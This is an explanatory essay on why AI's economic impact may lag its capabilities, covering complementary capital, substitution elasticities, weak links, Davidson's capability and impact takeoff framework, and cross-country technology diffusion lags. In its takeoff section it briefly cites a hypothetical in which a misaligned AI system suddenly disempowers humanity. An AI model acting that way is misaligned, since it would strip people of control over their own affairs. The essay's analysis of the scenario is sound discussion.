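# Complementary Capital, Absorptive Capacity and the Speed of AI's Economic Impact

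## Capability, adoption and impact

Complementary capital is the accumulated stock of equipment, infrastructure, skills, software, data and ways of organising work that a technology needs around it. Absorptive capacity is the ability of a firm or country to recognise, take in and use knowledge developed elsewhere. Economists use the two ideas to explain why output often rises only long after an invention, and why the gains come earlier in some places than in others. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems could change the economy substantially almost as soon as they become very capable, or only years later. The timing depends in good part on how quickly the surrounding stock of skills, machines and rules can grow.

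On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with Anthropic's AI system Claude. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof one day after its release. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records independent checks that it passed.

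The leading laboratories also build their software largely with AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April, up from 50% the previous autumn, and engineers approve what goes in. National productivity statistics, meanwhile, show only a small effect traceable to AI.

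### From invention to reorganised work

These facts are compatible, because they describe different stages of a long process. Each stage has its own yardstick.

| Stage | What happens | Usual measures |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A laboratory builds a system that can do something new | Benchmark scores, proofs, length of task the system completes reliably |
| Product | A company turns the system into something others can buy and run | Release date, price per task, reliability in customers' hands |
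| Adoption | A firm, household or country starts using it | Share of firms or people with any use; adoption lag |
| Intensive use | Users hand it a large part of the work it could do | Hours, spending or tasks per user |
| Reorganisation | Users redesign jobs, processes and products around it | Spending on redesign and training; eventually, productivity |

The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. Intensity of use is how heavily people use it once it has arrived. A survey of adoption alone can mislead, because a firm where two people use a chatbot to help with letters and a firm that has rebuilt its whole claims department both count as adopters. Productivity comes last in the chain. Economists usually use the word to mean total factor productivity, which is output relative to all measured inputs combined. A firm that doubles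 its output by doubling its staff and machines has not raised its total factor productivity.

Progress in capability is easy to see. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks, and Anthropic estimates that task length has recently doubled roughly every four months. These figures don't measure how heavily people use the systems or what they have reorganised in order to use them.

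Anthropic is a useful place to observe the later stages because it has almost no adoption lag and its staff understand the product as well as almost anyone. Even there, measures closer to results give smaller numbers. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people from its research teams, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as they would have without AI, and Anthropic suspects the real figure was somewhat lower. In September, the company estimated that Claude "leads" about a quarter of its AI research and development work, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

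Between August and October 2026, the evaluation organisation METR spent 11 weeks assessing how much faster AI models were improving. It estimated roughly twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks, as Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and including other laboratories' models lowers it to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR also discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

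Eight, four and two are different quantities from different months, so the sequence does not measure a rate of loss. It is still roughly what one would expect if writing code is one of several inputs, along with computing power, review and the judgement to pick experiments worth running.

Economists call two inputs complements when each makes the other more productive, so a shortage of one lowers the value of the other. If Anthropic's engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, review limits the pace of development, even if Claude writes faster. The company has responded by having an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

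A similar shortage has appeared outside the company. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a cyber-defence effort, the model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software systems. According to Anthropic, the bottleneck in cyber defence has moved from finding flaws to patching them. Patching requires maintainers, testing and planned downtime at many organisations, and a model that is better at finding flaws does not provide these.

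### Why the users have to invent too

Some inventions ask very little of their surroundings. A better light bulb fits the old socket. Electric power, when it was new, fitted hardly anything. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a working paper that the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995, set out a theory of the demanding cases, with the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor as examples. A general-purpose technology, in their sense, has three properties:

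- It is pervasive: most sectors of the economy use it as an input.
- It has a lot of room for technical improvement, and keeps improving.
- It has what they call innovational complementarities. When the technology improves, research and development in the sectors that use it becomes more productive, which prompts further inventions there.

The delay comes mostly from the last property. An electric motor only turns a shaft. A textile manufacturer still has to work out which machine the shaft should drive and where in the building to put it, and the answer is different in food processing. Similarly, a language model can draft a discharge letter on the day a hospital buys it, but the hospital still needs a procedure that sets out which records the model sees, who checks the draft, and what the doctors do with the time they save. At first nobody sells that procedure, so the hospital has to invent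 it. Such inventions are usually small, but they cost money and sometimes fail.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that the maker of a technology and its users both innovate too little and too late if they deal with each other only through arm's-length trade. The maker gains when users invent applications, because demand grows, and the users gain when the maker improves the technology, so neither side collects the whole benefit of its own effort. Difficulty in forecasting what the other side will do makes the problem worse. A hospital that expects a much better model next year has some reason to put off designing a procedure around this year's, and a doubling time of four months makes this a practical concern. Once the feedback between the two sides gets going, it helps growth, because each good application helps pay for a better core technology, which raises the return on inventing in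 every other sector.

It is unclear how far this applies to AI, because an AI system might do part of the user's inventing, whereas a motor could not help design a factory. Claude reviewing Claude's code is a modest example.

### What a firm owns and what it can judge

Much of a firm's complementary capital is intangible, such as redesigned processes and training, which official statistics mostly miss. Building up physical or intangible capital quickly brings adjustment costs, meaning output lost or money spent because of the rapid change. For example, experienced staff spend time teaching instead of producing, and the firm runs the old system alongside the new one for a while.

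The result can be a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity falls while firms build complements, then rises once the complements start to raise output. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, found that American productivity growth tended to be lower during electrification (which they date from 1894 to 1930) and the information technology era (from 1971) than at other times. This fits a J-curve, though other changes in those decades may also have affected productivity. Weak measured productivity in the early years of AI is therefore compatible with either a large later gain or none.

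A firm can have plenty of complementary capital and still lack absorptive capacity. For example, a regional insurer with money, ten years of digitised claims and a modern computer system might buy an AI agent to settle household claims. If nobody on its staff can tell whether the agent's refusals are sound, test it on awkward cases or compare it with rival products, the insurer will end up either trusting output it cannot judge or paying people to redo every claim by hand.

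The owner of a small machine shop has a background in machine learning. She knows which system would schedule her lathes well, what mistakes it would make and how to catch them. But her job records are on paper, the lathes have no sensors, and the bank will not lend her the money to change that.

A loan would probably fix the machine shop's problem within months. Money would help the insurer less, because it would have to recognise an expert before it could hire one. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, whose 1990 paper made "absorptive capacity" a standard term, argued that it depends on the related knowledge an organisation already has. The two concepts overlap somewhat in practice, because trained staff are part of a firm's complementary capital and also supply most of its absorptive capacity.

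### Two kinds of takeoff

Forecasters who worry about the speed of AI progress use the word "takeoff" in two senses that are easy to confuse. The *Takeoff speeds report*, which Davidson (2023) summarises in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, distinguishes them. Capability takeoff is the period in which AI systems, taken together, approach and then surpass human intelligence. Impact takeoff is the period in which AI's effect on the world goes from noticeable to transformative.

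To measure the capability takeoff, Davidson mostly counts the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. His median estimate was three years, and he guessed that AI would need less than one more year to go from matching human professionals to far surpassing them.

He measures impact by world output. A significant economic effect adds about $5 trillion a year, and a transformative one is a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, such as a tenfold rise in the growth rate. Growth has recently been near 3% a year, so a tenfold rise would bring it to about 30%, the threshold above which economists call growth explosive.

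Davidson counts AI as able to "readily" perform a task only if the engineering and workflow changes would be profitable and organisations could finish them within a year by making them a priority. His measure of capability therefore already includes a little of the complementary reorganisation, although organisations may not make it a priority. He estimates that AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, since labour earns about half of a $100 trillion world economy and a fifth of that half is $10 trillion. This estimate assumes that firms deploy AI wherever it is profitable, and Davidson says that his model ignores the lags between developing AI and deploying it.

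The impact takeoff can be slower or faster than the capability takeoff. Regulation, safety concerns and other obstacles might keep advanced AI out of most of the economy and then ease gradually over decades, so that a slow impact takeoff follows a fast capability takeoff. The impact takeoff would be the faster of the two if the delay before broad adoption shrank as the systems improved. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation holds AI's economic effect near zero until a misaligned system, one with goals its makers did not intend, suddenly disempowers humanity.

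The average delay therefore doesn't determine how abrupt the effects will be. Suppose AI passes the 20% mark in year 0 and the 100% mark in year 3. If the economy needs ten years to absorb each level, the effects arrive in years 10 and 13, which is later but just as abrupt. If it needs five years for the first level and fifteen for the last, the effects spread out from year 5 to year 18. If it needs five years for the first and three for the last, the whole change falls between year 5 and year 6.

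How long the delay lasts is thus a separate question from which kind of takeoff it slows. The delay can slow capability as well as impact, because the economy feeds back into capability. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the framework, describes two such feedback loops. Better AI automates more tasks, which increases its economic impact and attracts investment in better AI. It also speeds up hardware progress, which makes computing power cheaper. Missing complements weaken the first loop if they reduce what AI earns. A shortage of chips or electricity would affect developers directly, and Anthropic lists both among the things that could stall progress.

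AI research, however, is mostly cognitive work inside a few firms that have already reorganised around AI. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Capability could plausibly keep improving while the insurers and hospitals are still writing their procedures.

AI's economic impact depends heavily on whether plentiful AI labour can substitute for whatever remains scarce. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. When it is below one, the scarce input limits output. In Davidson's growth model, if technology and physical capital stay fixed, even an unlimited supply of cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold. He thinks that going from 100 billion to a trillion AI systems of human ability might increase output by much less than a factor of two.

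## How a scarce input caps the gain from an abundant one

Davidson's fourfold limit comes from a formula that runs through much of the economics of AI and growth, the constant-elasticity production function. With AI as one input and everything else as the other, it is:

Y = [a·X^ρ + (1 − a)·R^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, X is the amount of AI, and R is the amount of everything else, such as human labour, machines and land. Economists often measure all three relative to a starting year, so that each begins at 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much AI contributes at the start. In competitive markets it equals AI's initial share of all spending on inputs. σ is the elasticity of substitution. If AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to the rest, firms use about σ% more of it relative to the rest. The exponent ρ is σ rewritten to keep the formula short. At σ = 1 the formula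 involves a division by zero, so economists use its limit, Y = X^a·R^(1 − a), called the Cobb-Douglas function.

Suppose AI has a weight of 0.3 and becomes 1,000 times more abundant while everything else stays fixed. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.3/1,000 + 0.7), or about 1.43 times its old level. The AI term in the sum is already close to zero, so adding more AI can't raise output above 1/0.7 times its old level.

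| Elasticity | Output after 10 times more AI | Output after 1,000 times more AI | Ceiling | AI's final share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 0.04% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 7.9 | none | 30% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 104 | none | 93% |

Output has a ceiling only when the elasticity of substitution is below one, but in practice the change around one is gradual. At an elasticity of 0.9, the ceiling is about 25 times the old output, and a thousandfold increase in AI raises output to only 4.8 times its old level.

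The ceiling limits how large output can get, but not how quickly it gets there. If the economy grows to 1.43 times its size in three years, it grows by nearly 13% a year. Over thirty years, the same gain is 1.2% a year. A low elasticity can therefore still allow a few years of very fast growth. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) assume an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, and in their extreme scenario the American economy still grows by 15% a year in 2030, when AI does almost half of today's cognitive work.

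### Spending moves to what stays scarce

At an elasticity of 0.5, AI's share of spending falls from 30% to almost nothing even though the economy uses a thousand times more of it, because its price falls faster than its quantity rises. The economist William Baumol described this pattern in the 1960s. When one sector becomes much more productive and its output is a poor substitute for another sector's, the second sector's goods become relatively more expensive and take up a larger share of spending.

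The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* illustrates this with an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster and does nothing for construction, the economy may only double. The formula gives the same answer if the two sectors start equal and the elasticity is 0.5. The essay also cites the United States, where televisions and food became cheap while healthcare and education took a growing share of income.

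Computers offer a test. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti (2026) show in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the share of American business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. They regard the fall as what we should expect if the elasticity is below one. The fall does fit, but computing was also getting cheaper in the 1990s, when the share rose. Firms may have been finding new uses for computers then faster than the old uses were getting cheaper. The elasticity describes what happens when a machine gets cheaper for a fixed set of uses, not how quickly that set expands.

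The same shift also changes wages. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, wages in manual and interpersonal occupations, which AI does not directly affect, are 34% higher in 2030 than they would be without AI, while wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower.

### O-rings and weak links

In 1986 a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The accident partly inspired Michael Kremer's 1993 model of production, in which output is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ. Each q is the quality of one task, from 0 (the product is ruined) to 1 (the task is done perfectly).

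Suppose a product takes ten tasks and workers do each at a quality of 0.9. The product is then worth 0.9^10, or 35% of its potential value. If AI performs nine of the tasks perfectly, the value rises to 90%, and better AI on those nine adds nothing. Kremer's ceiling exists because nobody can do a task better than perfectly, so it is not quite the same as the ceiling in the constant-elasticity formula. His function also shows why firms would then work on the tenth task. Perfecting it would have added 4 percentage points before AI arrived, and it adds 10 points afterwards.

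In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) calls such hard-to-improve parts of production "weak links". A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Software may be another example, because AI has increased the amount of code programmers write by more than the amount of software they release.

Jones and Christopher Tonetti put weak links into a model with many tasks. In their model, a machine can fully replace a person within a task, but one task is a poor substitute for another, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3. For example, a firm can have software prepare its invoices, but extra invoices will not make up for missing deliveries. If machines became infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of current spending, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

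| Share of spending on the automated tasks | Gain at elasticity 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 33% (cognitive labour) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The first two rows are Jones and Tonetti's examples, and the others apply their formula to larger shares. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that, in the published version of his essay, Jones assumes AI replaces half of all inputs and calculates a gain of only 19%. The formula gives that figure at an elasticity of 0.2.

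These estimates of the gains are probably too low, even on the model's own assumptions, because they hold the output of the remaining tasks fixed. They leave out what displaced workers could add by moving into those tasks. Retraining an office worker as an electrician takes time, but quite a few people could make this kind of move over a decade.

The same logic applies to research. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) finds that making research machines 1% more productive initially speeds up progress by 1% times the machines' share of research spending. As the machines get better at a fixed set of tasks, that share shrinks, and so does the benefit of improving them further. For AI research, the scarce input might be computing power.

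### The Jones and Tonetti projections

To estimate when the gains will arrive as well as how large they can be, Jones and Tonetti need to know how quickly machines take over tasks from people. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several American industries and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in the private business sector in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In a typical year, machines took over about 2% of the tasks that people were still doing.

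In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm automates a task when a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker, so the switch itself gains nothing. The benefit comes afterwards, because machines keep improving while people hardly improve at any given task. Jones and Tonetti estimate that productivity has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster in machine tasks than in human tasks. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the later growth in total factor productivity would not have happened.

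They project this process forward in two ways. The first assumes that automation continues as it has in the past. Growth rises slowly from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at constant growth. The January 2026 draft by Jones and Tonetti put the gain at 19%, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

The second projection assumes that machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite just before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. Infinite income means that the equations no longer describe anything real. Jones's slides from May 2026 show growth reaching 13% in a similar case. In both cases, growth stays below the 30% threshold for explosive growth for well over a decade, even though the feedback loop between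 automation and new ideas is strong enough to eventually outweigh the limits set by scarce inputs.

The historical estimates behind the projections are less certain than the projections suggest. Jones and Tonetti call their measurement of automation "heroic". When they halve the pace of automation that ChatGPT reported, the 3.6-point lead of machines over people falls to 0.1. The fast projection also starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the American economy's average rate. The general argument that partial automation brings limited gains still holds, since it needs only an elasticity below one, but the projected dates are much less secure.

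### A low elasticity can be a delay

Substitution is usually harder in the short run than in the long run. Before a company builds a warehouse, it can choose between aisles for people and tracks for robots. Once it has built the aisles, a robot may be of little use until the building wears out. Economists call such equipment "putty-clay", because its designers can shape it freely before installation and hardly at all afterwards. Jobs can also become difficult to change when training, pay scales and shift patterns all assume a particular division of work.

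Suppose companies replace 5% of their warehouses each year, and AI becomes 1,000 times more abundant, with a weight of 0.3 as before. In the old buildings the elasticity is 0.5, so output rises to 1.43 times its old level. In the new ones the elasticity is 1, and output rises to 7.9 times its old level. Average output is about 1.8 times its old level after one year, 4.7 times after ten years and 7.9 times after twenty. An economist who fitted a single elasticity to the first year's figures would get roughly 0.6 and, although the figures were accurate, would wrongly infer that output could never rise above about 1.8 times its old level.

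Jones and Tonetti's model contains a version of this effect. Their elasticity of 0.3 describes substitution between tasks, but they point out that the elasticity between capital and labour as a whole is higher once firms can change which tasks they automate. Korinek and colleagues likewise assume that capital adjusts slowly before 2030, so part of the benefit from AI goes to the owners of existing capital as higher returns, which give investors a reason to build more.

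Investment cannot relieve some scarcities. Nobody can manufacture more land beside a harbour, and people may prefer a human nurse or goalkeeper. But the low elasticity seems unlikely to be permanent for most of the complements that hold back a hospital or a machine shop. It is more useful to know how long the procedures, sensors or power lines take to put in place, which an elasticity estimated from a few years of data does not show.

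### What the estimates measure

Most published elasticity estimates are for capital and labour in general. Jones and Tonetti cite a mean of 0.3 from a review of many studies by Gechert and colleagues, values between 0.5 and 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval, and values of about 0.4 to 0.5 from a 2025 paper by Young. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, so they consider 0.3 a reasonable choice. Korinek and colleagues take their figure of 0.5 from a study of just three broad groups of occupations, and they note that other estimates are above one.

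When cognitive labour is a third of spending, the gain from perfect automation is 19% at an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 and 238% at 0.75. Above one, the gain has no upper limit.

A deeper problem is that the estimates come from economies in which machines could do only some of the work. A loom could replace a weaver but not the foreman or the buyer, so as looms were added, there were soon too few people to work with them. AI that could do nearly every task would change s, the share of spending on automated tasks, as well as σ. At an elasticity of 0.3, raising the share from 90% to 99% increases the maximum gain from 2.7 times to 7.2 times, and at 100% there is no maximum. The last few tasks matter more than their share of spending suggests, which gives both optimists and skeptics a reason for caution. Excellent AI might disappoint if it leaves out 5% of the economy, and a modest-looking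 advance that covers that 5% could then have an enormous effect.

Economists and AI researchers tend to disagree on this point. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes their disagreement largely to how seriously they take weak links. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasts, found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will progress.

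Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes Jones's forecasts as too pessimistic. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI and robots to exceed human productivity by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. On this view, the elasticity "ceases to matter" once human labour is no longer the weak link.

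That last claim goes too far. The elasticity would still matter, but the scarce input would be something else, perhaps energy, as the post acknowledges. The argument depends mostly on the prediction about robots, which extends a trend in cognitive benchmarks to physical work. Progress on those benchmarks has been remarkably fast, and Jones and Tonetti's data end in 2023 at the latest, so their slow case may already be out of date for office work. But that progress is weaker evidence about how soon robots will be able to do physical jobs such as rewiring a house.

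### When capital can replace all labour

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, survey the growth models that deal with full automation and bring them into a common framework. In the simplest case, machines and people become perfect substitutes throughout the economy:

Y = A·K + B·L

K is the stock of machines and L is the number of workers. B is the output of a worker and A is the output of a machine, which can be thought of as the number of new machines it can build in a year. In today's economy, adding machines brings diminishing returns because there are too few people to work with them. In this model, the shortage of workers no longer limits growth. Machines build more machines, so output grows exponentially even if A never improves, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. If A does improve, growth keeps accelerating.

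The stock of machines grows at the saving rate times A, minus the rate at which machines wear out. Suppose people save 20% of output and 5% of the machines wear out each year. For the stock to grow by 30% a year, A would have to be 1.75, meaning that machines produce 1.75 times their own value annually. With A at 0.4, close to the current ratio of output to capital, growth would be only 3%. Full substitution removes the ceiling, but explosive growth also needs machines that are cheap compared with what they produce, or much higher saving.

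The substitution also has to reach most of the economy. If machines replace people only in making other machines, the number of machines can grow rapidly while producing consumer goods still depends on scarce workers. Trammell and Korinek note that consumption could grow quickly in such an economy if the elasticity of substitution in consumer production were exactly one, but they consider this a special case.

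They also show how a shortage of labour can bring about its own end. While people remain scarce, growth raises their wages. If engineers can build machines that do all work, even at a very high cost, rising wages will eventually make those machines profitable, even without a sudden advance in AI. This makes a permanent labour ceiling unlikely wherever full automation is technically possible, though the change could take a very long time if the machines start out expensive.

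Once labour is replaceable, land and natural resources are the obvious candidates for the next scarce input. Trammell and Korinek doubt that they will limit growth soon, since resources receive less than 5% of income and humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. If the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else is one, and land's share of income is 5%, long-run output grows 20 times as fast as productivity, so productivity growth of 1% a year would produce output growth of 20%.

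With a lower elasticity, a small share today is less reassuring, because the scarce input's share rises as everything else becomes plentiful. At an elasticity of 0.5, an input with a weight of 5% eventually caps output at 20 times its starting level. An economy growing by 30% a year would need more than eleven years to reach that cap, and its growth would slow well before then.

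## How long past technologies took to arrive and to be used heavily

An elasticity describes how much a scarce complement holds back output, but not for how long. Earlier technologies offer some evidence on that. Over the past two centuries, new inventions have reached most countries with shorter and shorter delays. But poorer countries have used them much less heavily than rich ones, and this gap tended to be wider for newer inventions, at least until mobile networks.

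### Hybrid corn and the S-shaped curve

American farmers began planting hybrid corn on a large commercial scale in the early 1930s. It yielded about 15 to 20% more than the older varieties, and by 1959 it covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Midwest's Corn Belt. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, described its spread in each state with a logistic curve:

Share = K / (1 + e^−(a + b·t))

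Here t is the year and K is the ceiling, the share of corn land that hybrids eventually reach. The slope b sets the speed, and a moves the whole curve earlier or later. The share rises slowly at first, fastest at half of K, and then levels off, so the graph looks like a stretched S. Hybrids take about four years to go from 12% to 88% of the ceiling when b is 1, and about eight years when b is 0.5.

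Hybrids covered 10% of the corn land in parts of Iowa by 1936, but did not reach that share in parts of Alabama and Georgia until after 1948. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), Griliches attributes the delay to a shortage of good seed in the South rather than to cautious farmers. A hybrid suited to Iowa's growing season often did poorly further south, so breeders had to develop new ones for each locality, and seed companies went first to the places where they expected the largest sales.

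The slope depended more on the farmers. A 15% increase in yield is worth more on a field that already yields well, and farmers on good land switched faster. Profit also explains much of the variation in ceilings. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, hybrids levelled off at 30 to 60% of the corn land because they were unprofitable on the rest.

Many later studies of this kind measure the share of farms, firms or households that use a technology at all, which doesn't show how heavily they use it. Griliches largely avoided this problem by measuring acreage. Almost no Iowa farmer planted hybrids on all his corn land the first time he tried them, so the share of farmers using hybrids would have been well above the share of land planted with them. Corn is also an easy case because an acre either grows hybrids or doesn't, so their use reaches a maximum when they cover all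 the corn land. Electricity use has no such natural maximum, and a country can reach the top of the S-curve, with every household connected, decades before its electricity use levels off.

### Separating arrival from intensity

Measuring total use instead of adopters has a different problem, because low use can't show whether a technology arrived late or arrived early and spread little. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), notes that Vietnam in 1994 had about as many personal computers per person as the United States had in 1980. Vietnam may have got computers late, or got them early and bought few.

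Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, found a way to tell these cases apart. They infer the date of arrival from the way a country's usage curve bends, and the intensity of use from its height. Simplified, their equation is:

ln(use) = h + g·t + c·ln(t − T) + terms for national income

"Use" can mean output, such as kilowatt-hours, or the number of machines in service. T is the year the technology arrived in the country, and h is the height of that country's curve. The long-run trend g and the constant c vary by technology but not by country.

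The term c·ln(t − T) produces the bend. In the model, a technology is a stream of improved versions, such as successive generations of steamship. Each additional version makes less difference the more versions a country already has, so use grows quickly after arrival and then slows. If c is 1, this term adds 10 percentage points to annual growth ten years after arrival, but only 2 points after fifty years. Comin and Hobijn estimate T as the value that best fits the observed slowdown. The adoption lag is T minus the year of invention.

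Once T is known, the height of a country's curve shows how intensively it uses the technology. If two countries' curves bend in the same way in the same years but one is lower, the technology arrived in both at the same time, and the country with the lower curve uses it less.

An earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008), illustrates the method with steam and motor merchant ships, which it dates from an American patent of 1788. The estimated arrival dates are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Japan's curve is steeper than Argentina's, which implies a later start, and higher, which implies heavier use. The equation explains only 14% of the variation in Japan, compared with 95% in the United States, because Japan lost almost its entire merchant fleet in the Second World War.

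Such cases are a weakness of the method. It also fails when the records begin late, because a curve that has already straightened out contains little information about its start. Comin and Hobijn discarded about a third of their estimates, mostly because they implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before anyone invented it. The assumption that c is the same everywhere has held up better. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, let c vary by country and found no statistically significant difference in 94% of cases.

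Comin and Mestieri express intensity as an index in units of productivity. In their model, a 1% rise in the index raises the output made with a technology by about 4.6%, so half the intensity means far less than half the use if income and everything else are equal.

### Earlier arrival, lighter use

Comin and Hobijn applied the method to 15 technologies in 166 countries and found a mean adoption lag of 45 years. The lags vary enormously, but they are shorter for newer technologies. In the 2008 draft, a technology invented ten years later had, on average, a lag 4.3 years shorter. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so the acceleration started long before computers. Comin and Hobijn estimate that differences in when countries adopted technologies account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between them.

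Comin and Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and found that the mean lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country was 42 years. The gap in arrival dates between Western and non-Western countries narrowed over time. Their trend lines put it at about 42 years for a technology invented in 1820 and less than five years for one invented in 1980. But the gap in how intensively countries used the technologies widened. Intensity of use in non-Western countries averaged 47% of the Western level, and the trend falls from about 55% for a technology invented in 1820 to 25% for one invented in 1980.

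Griliches had similarly suspected that new techniques might widen regional differences in income within the United States. Hybrid corn was worth most on land that was already good, and the seed companies served that land first.

Comin and Mestieri put their two trends into a growth model. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, and the model reproduced about three quarters of this increase. When they let the lags shrink but kept intensity of use at its early level, relative incomes in 2000 were almost the same as in 1820. Late arrival explains part of the divergence in the nineteenth century, while less intensive use explains the divergence in the twentieth. The exercise assumes that 25 technologies represent all technology, and it does not explain why poorer countries used them less.

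Fink and colleagues extended the data to 31 technologies, adding solar and wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. The mean lag across 139 countries is 41 years.

| Technology | Year of invention used | Mean lag in years | Mean intensity (advanced economies = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 117 | 86 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46 |
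| Tractors | 1892 | 65 | 57 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 76 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 43 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44 |
| 2G networks | 1991 | 8 | 110 |
| 3G networks | 2001 | 7 | 98 |
| 4G networks | 2009 | 2 | 135 |

Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies, on average, 53% as intensively as advanced ones, although one of their regressions gives 44%. Mobile networks are the main exception. They describe this as leapfrogging, because countries that had never built many fixed telephone lines went straight to mobile.

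The leap is smaller than the table suggests. For 2G, 3G and 4G, the working paper counts everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. The mobile phone series counts users, and its index is only 43, though those data are older and some of the gap may have closed since. 5G has also opened a new gap. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* reports that 12% of Africans had access to it in 2023, compared with 74% of Europeans. Coverage can still lead to heavy use when somebody invents a good local application, such as Kenya's mobile money service M-Pesa.

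Fink and colleagues find that the intensity gap has been closing for technologies invented after 1990. Those technologies are the same three mobile networks, so the finding is mostly about coverage.

### What the trend implies for an invention of 2022

Fink and colleagues also fit a trend to the logarithm of the adoption lag. For all technologies together, it is:

ln(lag) = 4.350 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820)

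For an invention from 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, the right-hand side is 4.350 − 2.242 = 2.108, or a lag of about 8 years. The trend for inventions after 1990 is much steeper, with a constant of 11.96 and a slope of 0.0570. For 2022, it gives 0.446, or a lag of about 1.6 years.

Neither figure is a forecast. The steeper trend comes from 90 estimates for three mobile network technologies. A company that already had 3G masts, customers and a billing system did not have to build a 4G business from nothing. Fink and colleagues also had to discard about 60% of their country estimates for these networks because the method worked poorly on them.

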